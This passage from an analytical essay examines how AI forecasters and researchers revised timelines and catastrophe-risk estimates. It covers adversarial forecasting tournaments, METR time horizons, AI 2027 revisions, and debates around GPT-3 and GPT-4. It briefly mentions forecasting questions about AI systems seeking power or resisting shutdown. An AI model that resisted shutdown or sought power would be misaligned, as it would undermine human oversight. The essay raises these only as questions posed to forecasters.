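They now disagree by 22.7 percentage points. If METR finds these abilities, the gap will grow to about 30 points, and if it doesn't, the gap will shrink to about 19. Using a probability between their two estimates of how likely METR is to find them, the researchers expect the result to reduce the disagreement by about one point on average, or 5%.

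Even this small convergence depends on whose forecast of METR's finding is right. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the martingale property requires her belief to stay the same on average, so she should expect no convergence. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap should shrink by about 8%. When two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened can't be expected to bring them closer together in percentage points. A near-term crux can therefore help only if they disagree about the near term, and such disagreements explained very little of the gap on most of the questions the institute tried.

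The sceptics' low starting point also limited the changes they could expect. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later giving it 1%. The sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance that METR would find these abilities, but if it had, the median sceptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. The median concerned participant would have given 25% if METR found them and about 23% if it didn't, so the sceptics were proportionally more responsive to the evidence.

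The two groups otherwise wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about technologies that could kill everyone and about AI systems caught seeking power. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, this was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. The researchers think participants would mainly see such a change as a sign of important new information. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, but groups that trust different people can keep disagreeing for a long time. The median sceptic, for example, wouldn't have moved at all if the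 alignment researchers had changed their minds.

Advances in ability had surprisingly little effect on participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One candidate crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median sceptic thought this had a 20% chance of happening, and the median concerned participant 10%. The median sceptic's risk estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's median was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, so it would, if anything, have made them slightly less worried. By their own estimates, a result like the mathematical proofs of 2026 should hardly change how likely these people think catastrophe is, even if it contradicts their forecasts of AI's mathematical ability. Someone who doesn't change their risk estimate after a capability jump isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence, particularly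 if they said beforehand that the jump wouldn't matter.

### Facts and base rates

The two groups made similar forecasts on some long-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The median sceptic also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of a broader set of disasters in the next thousand years, such as one that halved the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

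The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about how soon such AI would become dangerous. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics. Events will eventually settle this factual disagreement, but both dates fall well after 2030, when most of the cruxes resolve.

The two groups disagreed partly about which past cases to use for a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a set of earlier cases. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction very unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No single observation shows which set of cases AI belongs to.

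Two people with different base rates can agree about new evidence and still not converge. Suppose both think an alarming demonstration is ten times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is otherwise. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% should move to 1%, and a concerned person who starts at 25% should move to 77%. Both have revised correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 25 percentage points to 76. To bring the sceptic up to 25%, the demonstration would have to be 333 times as probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe.

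They also disagreed about which outcome requires more steps. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and some of the concerned replied that many would have to go right for it to survive. An outcome that requires six steps, each with an even chance, has a probability of 1.6%. A list of the steps to one outcome is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the other outcome requires more.

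These differences probably go beyond AI. In the 2022 tournament, people who estimated a higher risk from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Karger suggests in the interview that the underlying disagreement may be about how fragile the world is, or how well governments respond to danger. The sceptics also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps less, whatever the subject.

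These results come from 22 people whom the Forecasting Research Institute selected because they strongly disagreed. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned group. People with more moderate views might change their minds more easily. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* also points out that if one question could remove most of a disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less.

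### Saying in advance what would count

Conditional questions can work much better when the dispute is about the near future. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The participants were asked how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast, so that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts a better algorithm as equal to the extra computing power that would have produced the same improvement.

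| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap between the two groups shrinks by about 80% when both assume the month-long result happens. A superforecaster who gave the superforecasters' median answers could think that result had at most a 44% chance of happening, because 44% of 18% already accounts for the full 8%. An expert who gave the experts' median answers could think it nearly certain. The groups may therefore have disagreed mainly about whether AI would soon be able to do such research, and much less about what would follow if it could. This is only one possible explanation, because the medians in each row may belong to different people.

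Neither group thought it would learn much if AI beat humans at the day-long tasks in RE-Bench. Many participants already expected that result. Even a very impressive score is weak evidence about whether progress is about to speed up if that score is about equally likely either way.

The superforecasters and experts disagreed again about how a threefold acceleration in progress would affect society. The questions covered events such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed that progress became three or even ten times as fast, so they remained far apart.

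The experts and superforecasters may not have been imagining the same scenario. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were divided on this and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a similar problem with questions such as whether an AI will resist being shut down. A worried person may picture a model defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures something harmless that only technically fits the wording. Both can give sensible answers, but they are in effect answering different questions.

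METR calls the results only suggestive. One of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and answers to several questions differed by factors on the order of thousands, which makes the medians fragile. People may also be poor at predicting how they will revise a belief. Asking the same 18 people again once AI has passed or failed the month-long test would show how well they predicted their own revisions.

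In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute applied conditional questions to biological risk in *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*. Experts forecast when AI models would match virologists on a test, and said how much that would change their estimate of the risk. Models had already done it. Once experts learn this, the estimate they gave for the hypothetical case should become their actual estimate, unless they can name something else that has changed. Like the superforecasters who hadn't heard of Minerva in 2022, these experts were wrong partly because they didn't know what models could already do.

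### Before and after o3

The AI Digest survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December, which created a natural experiment. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) compared the answers from before and after the announcement and found that the later ones generally predicted faster progress.

The difference was clearest on FrontierMath, where the best score had been 2% until o3 reached 24%. The median early respondent had expected less than 24% by the end of 2025, so o3 passed that forecast a year early. The median for the whole survey was 40%, so the median late respondent must have forecast at least 40%.

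The early and late respondents were different people, so what looks like a large and prompt revision may reflect a change in who answered. Several well-known researchers shared their own forecasts, which may have drawn in some of their followers. People who found the survey in the weeks after o3 may already have been more excited about AI than earlier respondents. They could also have been less excited, if the keenest followers of AI answered in the first few days.

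The late respondents also had a new starting point. Someone who had expected FrontierMath scores to rise from 2% to 20% over the year, and who added those 18 points to o3's score, would have forecast 42% without expecting faster progress than before. Their forecast had to rise at least to o3's score, since the best score so far can't fall. A forecast of 40% therefore doesn't show whether o3 made people expect faster progress from then on or only changed their view of how far AI had already come.

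The survey's questions about company revenue and the date of high-level machine intelligence would be a better guide, because o3 didn't directly change the starting point for either. A difference between early and late answers to those questions could still come from who answered late. Binksmith and colleagues could have ruled that out by asking the early respondents to forecast again in January.

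## Forecasters who publish their revised timelines

Unlike the respondents to the AI Digest survey, a few forecasters publish their timelines, publicly revise them and explain why, so readers can check whether each revision came from news about AI or a change of method. They are an unusual group because most study AI timelines for a living and talk to one another.

### Cotra's estimate from the brain

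In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She explained in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that such AI would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several guesses based on biology, such as the amount a human brain performs. She then projected when someone could afford it, given trends in spending, the price of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036 and put her median at about 2050.

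In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35% and moved her median to about 2040. It gives a likelihood ratio of about three, meaning that what she had learned or worked out since 2020 was about three times as probable if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Most of this revision came from further thought. Her main reason was that she now expected a less capable AI to be enough. She had pictured a system that could do nearly all scientific work, but a system that automated most AI research might soon produce one that could do the rest. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made their research ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Her second reason was that such a system might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, which would make it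 much cheaper to train.

Cotra ranked news about AI lower among her reasons for revising her timelines. Deep learning hadn't stalled, and some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted, though she suspected she was giving this too little weight. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, she was also surprised that companies weren't making more commercial use of language models, which pointed toward longer timelines.

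Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, traces most of the error in Cotra's 2020 date to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She had expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data put the figure at 3. Her estimates for spending and prices were close. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

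Cotra said in 2020 that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Her reasons for revising it in 2022 didn't include a new estimate of past algorithmic progress, although a reader asked about data suggesting that efficiency was already doubling every year. She seems to have underreacted by leaving an old assumption in place while reconsidering others. She knew she had a motive to revise her timelines slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier report look less reasonable. But she also noticed pressure to shorten them, since nearly all the criticism she heard came from people with shorter timelines.

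Her smaller revisions may be noise, since she wrote that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on different days. A reader also pointed out that her new forecast gave 10% to the years before 2026, only 5% to the years between 2026 and 2030, and 20% to the six years after that, a dip that is hard to justify.

### The dates behind AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others. In this scenario, AI takes over all coding at an AI company early in 2027 and becomes far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work by the end of the year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that on major points the scenario showed what the group thought most likely, though one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode (the most likely single date). Someone can think 2027 is the most likely single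 year for AGI and still think AGI will probably come later, but many readers took 2027 as the date the group expected.

When the group published later dates that winter, the Guardian and other newspapers compared the old mode with new medians or with a new model's output. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrected these comparisons by listing the two men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table also includes the April 2026 revision.

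| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | – | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
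| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's forecast moved 20 years earlier in 2020, the year of GPT-3, while the forecasts of researchers in the AI Impacts surveys hardly changed. The size of his revision is uncertain because Lifland reconstructed the first two dates from probabilities Kokotajlo had given on Metaculus, and because the November forecast was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Kokotajlo's median stayed within a range of about four years after 2020, so he seems to have made his large revision early. It is too soon to know whether that revision was the right size.

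Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 to 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, a run like that would happen about 3% of the time. The run is still weak evidence of underreaction, because one period of unexpectedly fast progress could have caused most of it. His reasons are better evidence. In 2021 he had discounted short timelines because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, he attributed his move to 2050 partly to the MATH results, which had forced him to adjust his intuitions, and partly to Kokotajlo's work.

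His median then fell another 15 years by mid-2024. This was his largest revision, and although he keeps unusually good records for a forecaster, he no longer remembers exactly why he made it. He thinks GPT-4 contributed to the first part of the change, perhaps along with Cotra's revision. The second part came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines.

### A new model moves the dates later

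During 2025 both medians moved later, Kokotajlo's by more than three years. A year passing without AGI could explain at most one year of that shift. In February he said the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between topping benchmarks and automating real work, although he suspected slower gains from training on more text had also shaped his intuitions.

Changes to the group's models then moved its forecasts by years. Its main milestone was a superhuman coder, an AI that would far outperform a company's best programmers. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), a May 2025 revision moved the median for this milestone from 2027 to 2029 in one model and from 2028 to 2030 in the other. In December the group replaced both with the model described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). That model extends METR's time horizon trend, then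 adjusts for growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with its own development. With Lifland's central settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

About two of those five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before that point. Expecting slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. The last year came from new parameter estimates. The AI Futures Project attributes 0.6 years of it to time horizons at the 80% success rate, which had grown more slowly than expected. Those 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total shift, are the only part that clearly came from news about AI.

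Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's because he had already allowed for mistakes in the earlier models. In April 2025, when the two models gave 2027 and 2028, his median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In December he gave mid-2032 for a similar milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

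Kokotajlo felt that full automation of coding couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. He also wrote that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his own in his next revision. This breaks the martingale property, under which a forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should do so at once. His next revision did shorten his timelines.

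Much simpler calculations can give similar dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts more than 99% automation of AI research in late 2032. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both models depend on recent growth in computing power and efficiency continuing, so both could be wrong for the same reason.

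### A measurement of 12 hours

On 14 January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She raised her forecast to 24 hours because progress might recently have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She had some reason for caution because she had just scored her 2025 forecasts, and nearly all of those for benchmarks were too high, according to Planned Obsolescence.

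METR then estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra had called her forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December. Time horizons would have to double about every three and a half months to reach 100 hours by then.

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To estimate a time horizon, METR tests a model on tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It then repeats the calculation on random samples of the tasks to see how much the result depends on which tasks it included, since a sample with more of the harder tasks gives a different time horizon (METR, 2026).

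Time-horizon estimates are least certain where there are few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, but only to 31. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. A model with an even chance on each of 19 tasks would solve between 6 and 13 of them about 94% of the time, so chance could change the result a great deal. METR had also guessed the human completion times for many of the longest tasks rather than measuring them. The interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace.

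The measurement alone therefore didn't refute Cotra's forecast. If time horizons had grown steadily from Opus 4.5's level to the 24 hours she predicted, the best model in early February would have had a horizon of about six and a half hours, which is inside the interval. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave more weight to the long tasks the model had solved, and to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

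She also argued that time horizons might soon rise much faster. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a project lasting months usually consists of smaller pieces. An AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might therefore complete far larger projects by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding it as a whole.

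Her revision was probably in the right direction, since by July the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. But METR may never be able to check the 100-hour figure. A comment on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that tasks become more expensive to create and time as they get longer, and that real work of more than 16 hours is rarely self-contained.

In both January and March, Cotra put the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 at 10%. In between, other forecasters told her this seemed a bit high, and in March she wrote that it felt about right "again". Her confidence in the estimate seems to have dipped and recovered without her published number changing.

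### The revisions of April and August 2026

In April Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time they were mostly responding to news. New models had kept to the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning over $2.5 billion a year. Kokotajlo had said in December that benchmark trends and revenue were among the evidence that would change his mind, which makes this revision easier to trust than one explained only afterwards.

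Kokotajlo also made a change that relied more on judgment. He had thought an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% success, but Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. At a steady four-month doubling time, that alone brings the date forward by about six months. He therefore used Opus 4.6 both as evidence of faster progress and as a reason to lower the requirement. These may be partly separate, since a model can be more useful than its test scores suggest. But an unusually good model is likely to be both useful and high-scoring, so counting both in full risks counting the same surprise twice.

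The AI Futures Project published another revision on 16 August, which moved the dates only slightly earlier. Its main change was a new way to estimate them, based on how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. If the amount by which this speed-up exceeds 1 grows exponentially, then:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required speed-up − 1) / (current speed-up − 1)]

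Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months, or about May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an April survey, which would leave 13 months. The lowest figure Kokotajlo considered plausible, 1.04 from METR's second trial with programmers, would leave 44 months. METR's first trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge the speed-up, so the new method avoids some of the problems with time horizons but still depends on a number that is hard to measure.

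Three estimates, based on time horizons, revenue and speed-up, gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement is only modest evidence, because he chose uncertain parameters for all three, though he says he chose them before seeing the results. The group's forecasts now also explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so a small difference between the old and new dates may come from this clarification.

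When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had affected the forecast, the group said no, because they already expected more powerful models every few months. The group had not published another revision by late November, so their forecasts don't yet reflect the autumn's mathematical proofs.

Lifland's median for full automation of coding went from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to mid-2030 in a year, if one treats the two coding milestones as equivalent. A two-year shift is small given his uncertainty. In December he gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2085. Neither man has enough resolved forecasts to show whether the shift was too large.

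### Greenblatt's return to 25%

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do all AI research and development by the start of 2029. He cut this to 15% in August and raised it to about 26% in spring 2026.

GPT-5 prompted the first revision, but in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt attributes it more to the year as a whole. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, faster than the 185 days in 2024. He still moved his dates later, because he had thought it quite possible that much more reinforcement learning would bring an 8-hour time horizon by then. He lowered his probability of full automation by the start of 2033 only from 50% to 45%, since steady progress still supported the longer-term trend.

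That autumn, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's official forecast a 6% chance of coming true. He also worked out what should happen along the way if the forecast were right. For instance, around October or November 2026, AI would usually be able to complete huge software projects whose results are easy to check, such as rewriting a major compiler.

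Greenblatt had reported a similar surprise months earlier in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He gave agents projects that would take a person years, and the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor. He had expected time horizons on easily checked tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they now seemed about 20 times as long. An AI can write tests for such a task and keep correcting its work until the tests pass, so a single mistake seldom ruins the project.

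Greenblatt didn't treat this as strong evidence for everything in Anthropic's forecast. Much of AI research takes substantial resources to check or needs good judgment, which he thought was improving more slowly. He also didn't react strongly to Opus 4.5 alone, because some models are bound to beat expectations. He became more confident when Opus 4.6 beat them again.

His first revision implies a likelihood ratio of about 1/2 and his second a ratio of about 2, so they cancel out. His total movement, by Augenblick and Rabin's measure, was 0.022, while his uncertainty rose slightly. That is too much movement for what he learned, but only by a trivial amount. Their rule of thumb also requires over 130 times as much data. He calls his guesses unstable and says he had moved towards longer timelines in the week before publishing, just from thinking more. So some of the movement is probably noise.

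### From gloom to excitement

These revisions were part of a wider change of mood. In October 2025 people in the industry were discussing interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about what AI still lacked. Two months later programmers such as Andrej Karpathy were marvelling at the kind of agents they had recently dismissed. In January 2026, as many people were changing their minds, Rob Wiblin released a video about why timelines had been getting longer, which he calls perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published.

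| Forecast | Early 2025 | Late 2025 to January 2026 | March to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland: automated coder (in early 2025, superhuman coder) | 2030 | Early to mid-2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Greenblatt: all AI research automated by the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | About 26% |
| Cotra: time horizon at the end of 2026 | – | 24 hours | Over 100 hours |
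| Wiblin: when automated AI research becomes plausible | – | 2029 to 2030 | 2028 |

Wiblin shortened his own timelines by about a year, citing useful agents, fast-growing revenue, faster research at Anthropic and the jump in ability with Mythos. In January, he had suggested that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models use more computing power on each question, which would soon have made AI more expensive than people. Redwood Research then found that on METR's tasks, AI's costs had stayed at about 3% of a human's as the tasks grew longer. Wiblin withdrew his argument only in part, because this was one analysis of one benchmark.

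The forecasters in the table generally moved their timelines by one to two years, or their probabilities by about 10 percentage points, which is much less than the wider mood changed. That mood probably overreacted in both directions, since Epoch AI's capability index showed no comparable swing, but nobody can test this because a mood has no stated probabilities.

In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher working for the US government, wrote that the world was at about the 90th percentile of his timelines from 2021, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI coming soon. Cotra wrote that she could no longer find a solid trend showing that full automation of AI research wouldn't happen soon. This was partly because METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models well. Losing that measure justifies a wider range of dates, including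 earlier ones, but doesn't itself show that progress has sped up.

The agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. Kokotajlo gave his median of late 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and in August 2026 he chose a slower doubling time partly because he respects Greenblatt's and Lifland's opinions. Much of the shift in early 2026 also came from the same few models and the same METR graph. Yet Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI have stayed about four years apart since January, although they work together and share a model. In April, both moved their medians by about a year and a half, which left the gap almost unchanged.

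## Public statements before and after GPT-3, GPT-4 and reasoning models

Most famous AI researchers make predictions in interviews and essays, without publishing probabilities as Cotra and Lifland do. They say that machines are close to some ability or far from it, or that a method will never reach it, and a few years later some of them say the opposite. These remarks are hard to score, but they often come with a theory of how AI works, so they can show researchers revising their theories as well as their timelines.

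Famous reversals are also unusual. Journalists report them because they are dramatic, and hardly anyone reports that a researcher still thinks the same. In LEAP, 74% of participants moved their forecasts of AI's impact by no more than a point between summer 2025 and spring 2026, while well-known programmers were announcing that everything had changed. Some opinions are also better for a person's career. A company's founder gains by sounding sure of its method, and a critic known for one position loses something by giving it up. Famous cases can show how particular people reasoned, but not how common that reasoning is.

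### Gwern's complaint about researchers

Soon after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that it supported an unpopular theory that intelligence needs little more than simple neural networks trained on varied data at an enormous scale. GPT-3 was evidence for this because OpenAI had changed little except the size, and prediction error kept falling along the trend set by smaller models.

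The essay explains why predicting text might produce understanding. A model that guesses at random has 8 bits of uncertainty about each character. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5 bits, and learning words and spelling reduces it to 3 or 4. Somewhere between 1 and 2 bits, the model writes sentences that sound human for a while. People reach about 0.7 bits. The remaining gap is mostly in knowledge and reasoning, including facts such as that ice cream freezes in a freezer or that a dead character can't speak. A model would have to get these things right to close the gap.

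Gwern had known this argument for years without believing it, because closing the gap might have required more text than exists or an impossibly large network. He had been sceptical of scaling since 2004, and in 2020 he expected the gains to be running out at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the gains were not running out. He wrote that he had been wrong and that the believers in scaling had been right. Readers can check this revision because he gave both the number he had expected and the result that contradicted it.

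He was much harsher about professional researchers, who he said had no coherent model of progress and "do not learn from any falsified predictions". He thought their reassurances about AI risk were meaningless because they would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true (a likelihood ratio of 1, in Bayesian terms). He asked anyone still certain that AGI was decades away whether they had written down a prediction of GPT-3's abilities beforehand, and what task or number would change their minds.

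Two years later Gwern recalled that the consensus at first was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing, but that within about six months researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Tetlock heard similar excuses about the Soviet Union, but Gwern's account doesn't establish that the same people dismissed the paper and later claimed to have foreseen it. The AI Impacts surveys give his complaint some support, since the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Researchers may also have had good reason to treat GPT-3 as weak evidence.

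Gwern was too pessimistic about AI laboratories when he thought it unlikely that many would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. In October 2020 he noted that nobody else had trained a model close to GPT-3's size, but by April 2022 DeepMind had announced a model with 280 billion parameters and Google one with 540 billion. The laboratories had changed course within two years, even if few of their researchers admitted a mistake in public.

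### The prompts that GPT-3 failed

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both of New York University, drew the opposite conclusion from GPT-3. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) concluded that the model learned how words go together but nothing about the world, and that more data would make it more fluent without making it trustworthy. They gave six short stories that GPT-3 had continued badly. In one, someone added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drank it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court.

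When Marcus and Davis reworded the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the drink was safe. To Gwern, this kind of success showed that the model had the knowledge and the first prompt had failed to bring it out. Marcus and Davis replied that a user can't tell in advance which wording will work. Both points are sound, but Gwern's is about what the network had learned, and theirs is about whether anyone could rely on it.

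In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the published prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. His post *My Bet* (2022) argued that each failure Marcus found tended to disappear within a year or two, in the next model. Davis and Marcus then reran their whole collection of prompts in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, one of Alexander's readers tried the fifteen prompts from his post.

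| Prompts | Model | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nine that GPT-2 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 5 to 7 |
| Six that GPT-3 had failed | GPT-3, 2022 version | 4.5 |
| The whole collection, 157 runs | GPT-3, 2020 version | 45% |
| The whole collection, 80 runs | GPT-3, 2022 version | 50% |
| The fifteen published failures | GPT-4 | 15 |

Alexander's result looks much better than Davis and Marcus's partly because he retested only failures. A model that gets each prompt right half the time will get about half of its earlier failures right on a second attempt, even if it hasn't improved. The full list in Marcus and Davis (2020), *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, shows that this was a real problem. They had run most prompts at two settings, and at least two of the six published failures were successes at the other setting. In one published failure, the 2020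 model sawed a door in half to get a wide table through the doorway, but at the other setting it took the table apart.

Davis and Marcus's comparison also has problems. In 2020 they called their totals "essentially meaningless" because they had chosen prompts to be hard, included near-duplicates and dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 had handled well. Two years later they used the same totals as a baseline. With so few runs, the data are consistent with anything from a small decline to an improvement of nearly 20 points. They also marked strictly, failing one answer about a diner with no spoon only because it suggested asking the waiter for a fork as an alternative. They wrote that the newer model was much less likely to give absurd answers, but their scores mostly did not reflect this improvement.

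GPT-4's perfect score is harder to dismiss. The prompts had been public for years and OpenAI could have trained on them, but GPT-4 answered a couple of reworded versions equally well. A larger model with more training had acquired whatever GPT-3 lacked on these fifteen prompts, without a separate module for common sense.

Marcus had already responded to this kind of evidence in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly, but denied that they understood the world any better, since he and Davis could still easily break them. But if his theory allows for every example to be corrected, the examples can't test it. Marcus said he could retire if language models, without help from symbolic systems, ever stopped being "inherently weak" at understanding the physical and psychological world, but he didn't say what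 score would show this.

He offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. Both agreed that the next model would be better and would still make mistakes, so no result of the bet could have changed either man's mind. They disagreed about whether the mistakes would keep shrinking until they stopped mattering.

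Alexander bet one of his readers that image generators would be able to draw complicated scenes on request by June 2025. He declared victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers objected to how he had judged the images, and won in 2025. He was right about the general trend but accepted the first favourable evidence too quickly.

### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the minds of some people with much more to lose by admitting it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had spent decades arguing that real thought was far more subtle than anything in AI.

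| | Earlier view | Statement in 2023 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or more | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | Networks may learn better than brains do |
| Bengio | Human-level AI was decades or even centuries away | A few years to a few decades | Machines had mastered language sooner than he expected |
| Hofstadter | Rivals to human thought were too distant to worry about | They may soon eclipse humanity | A network without internal loops could do so much |

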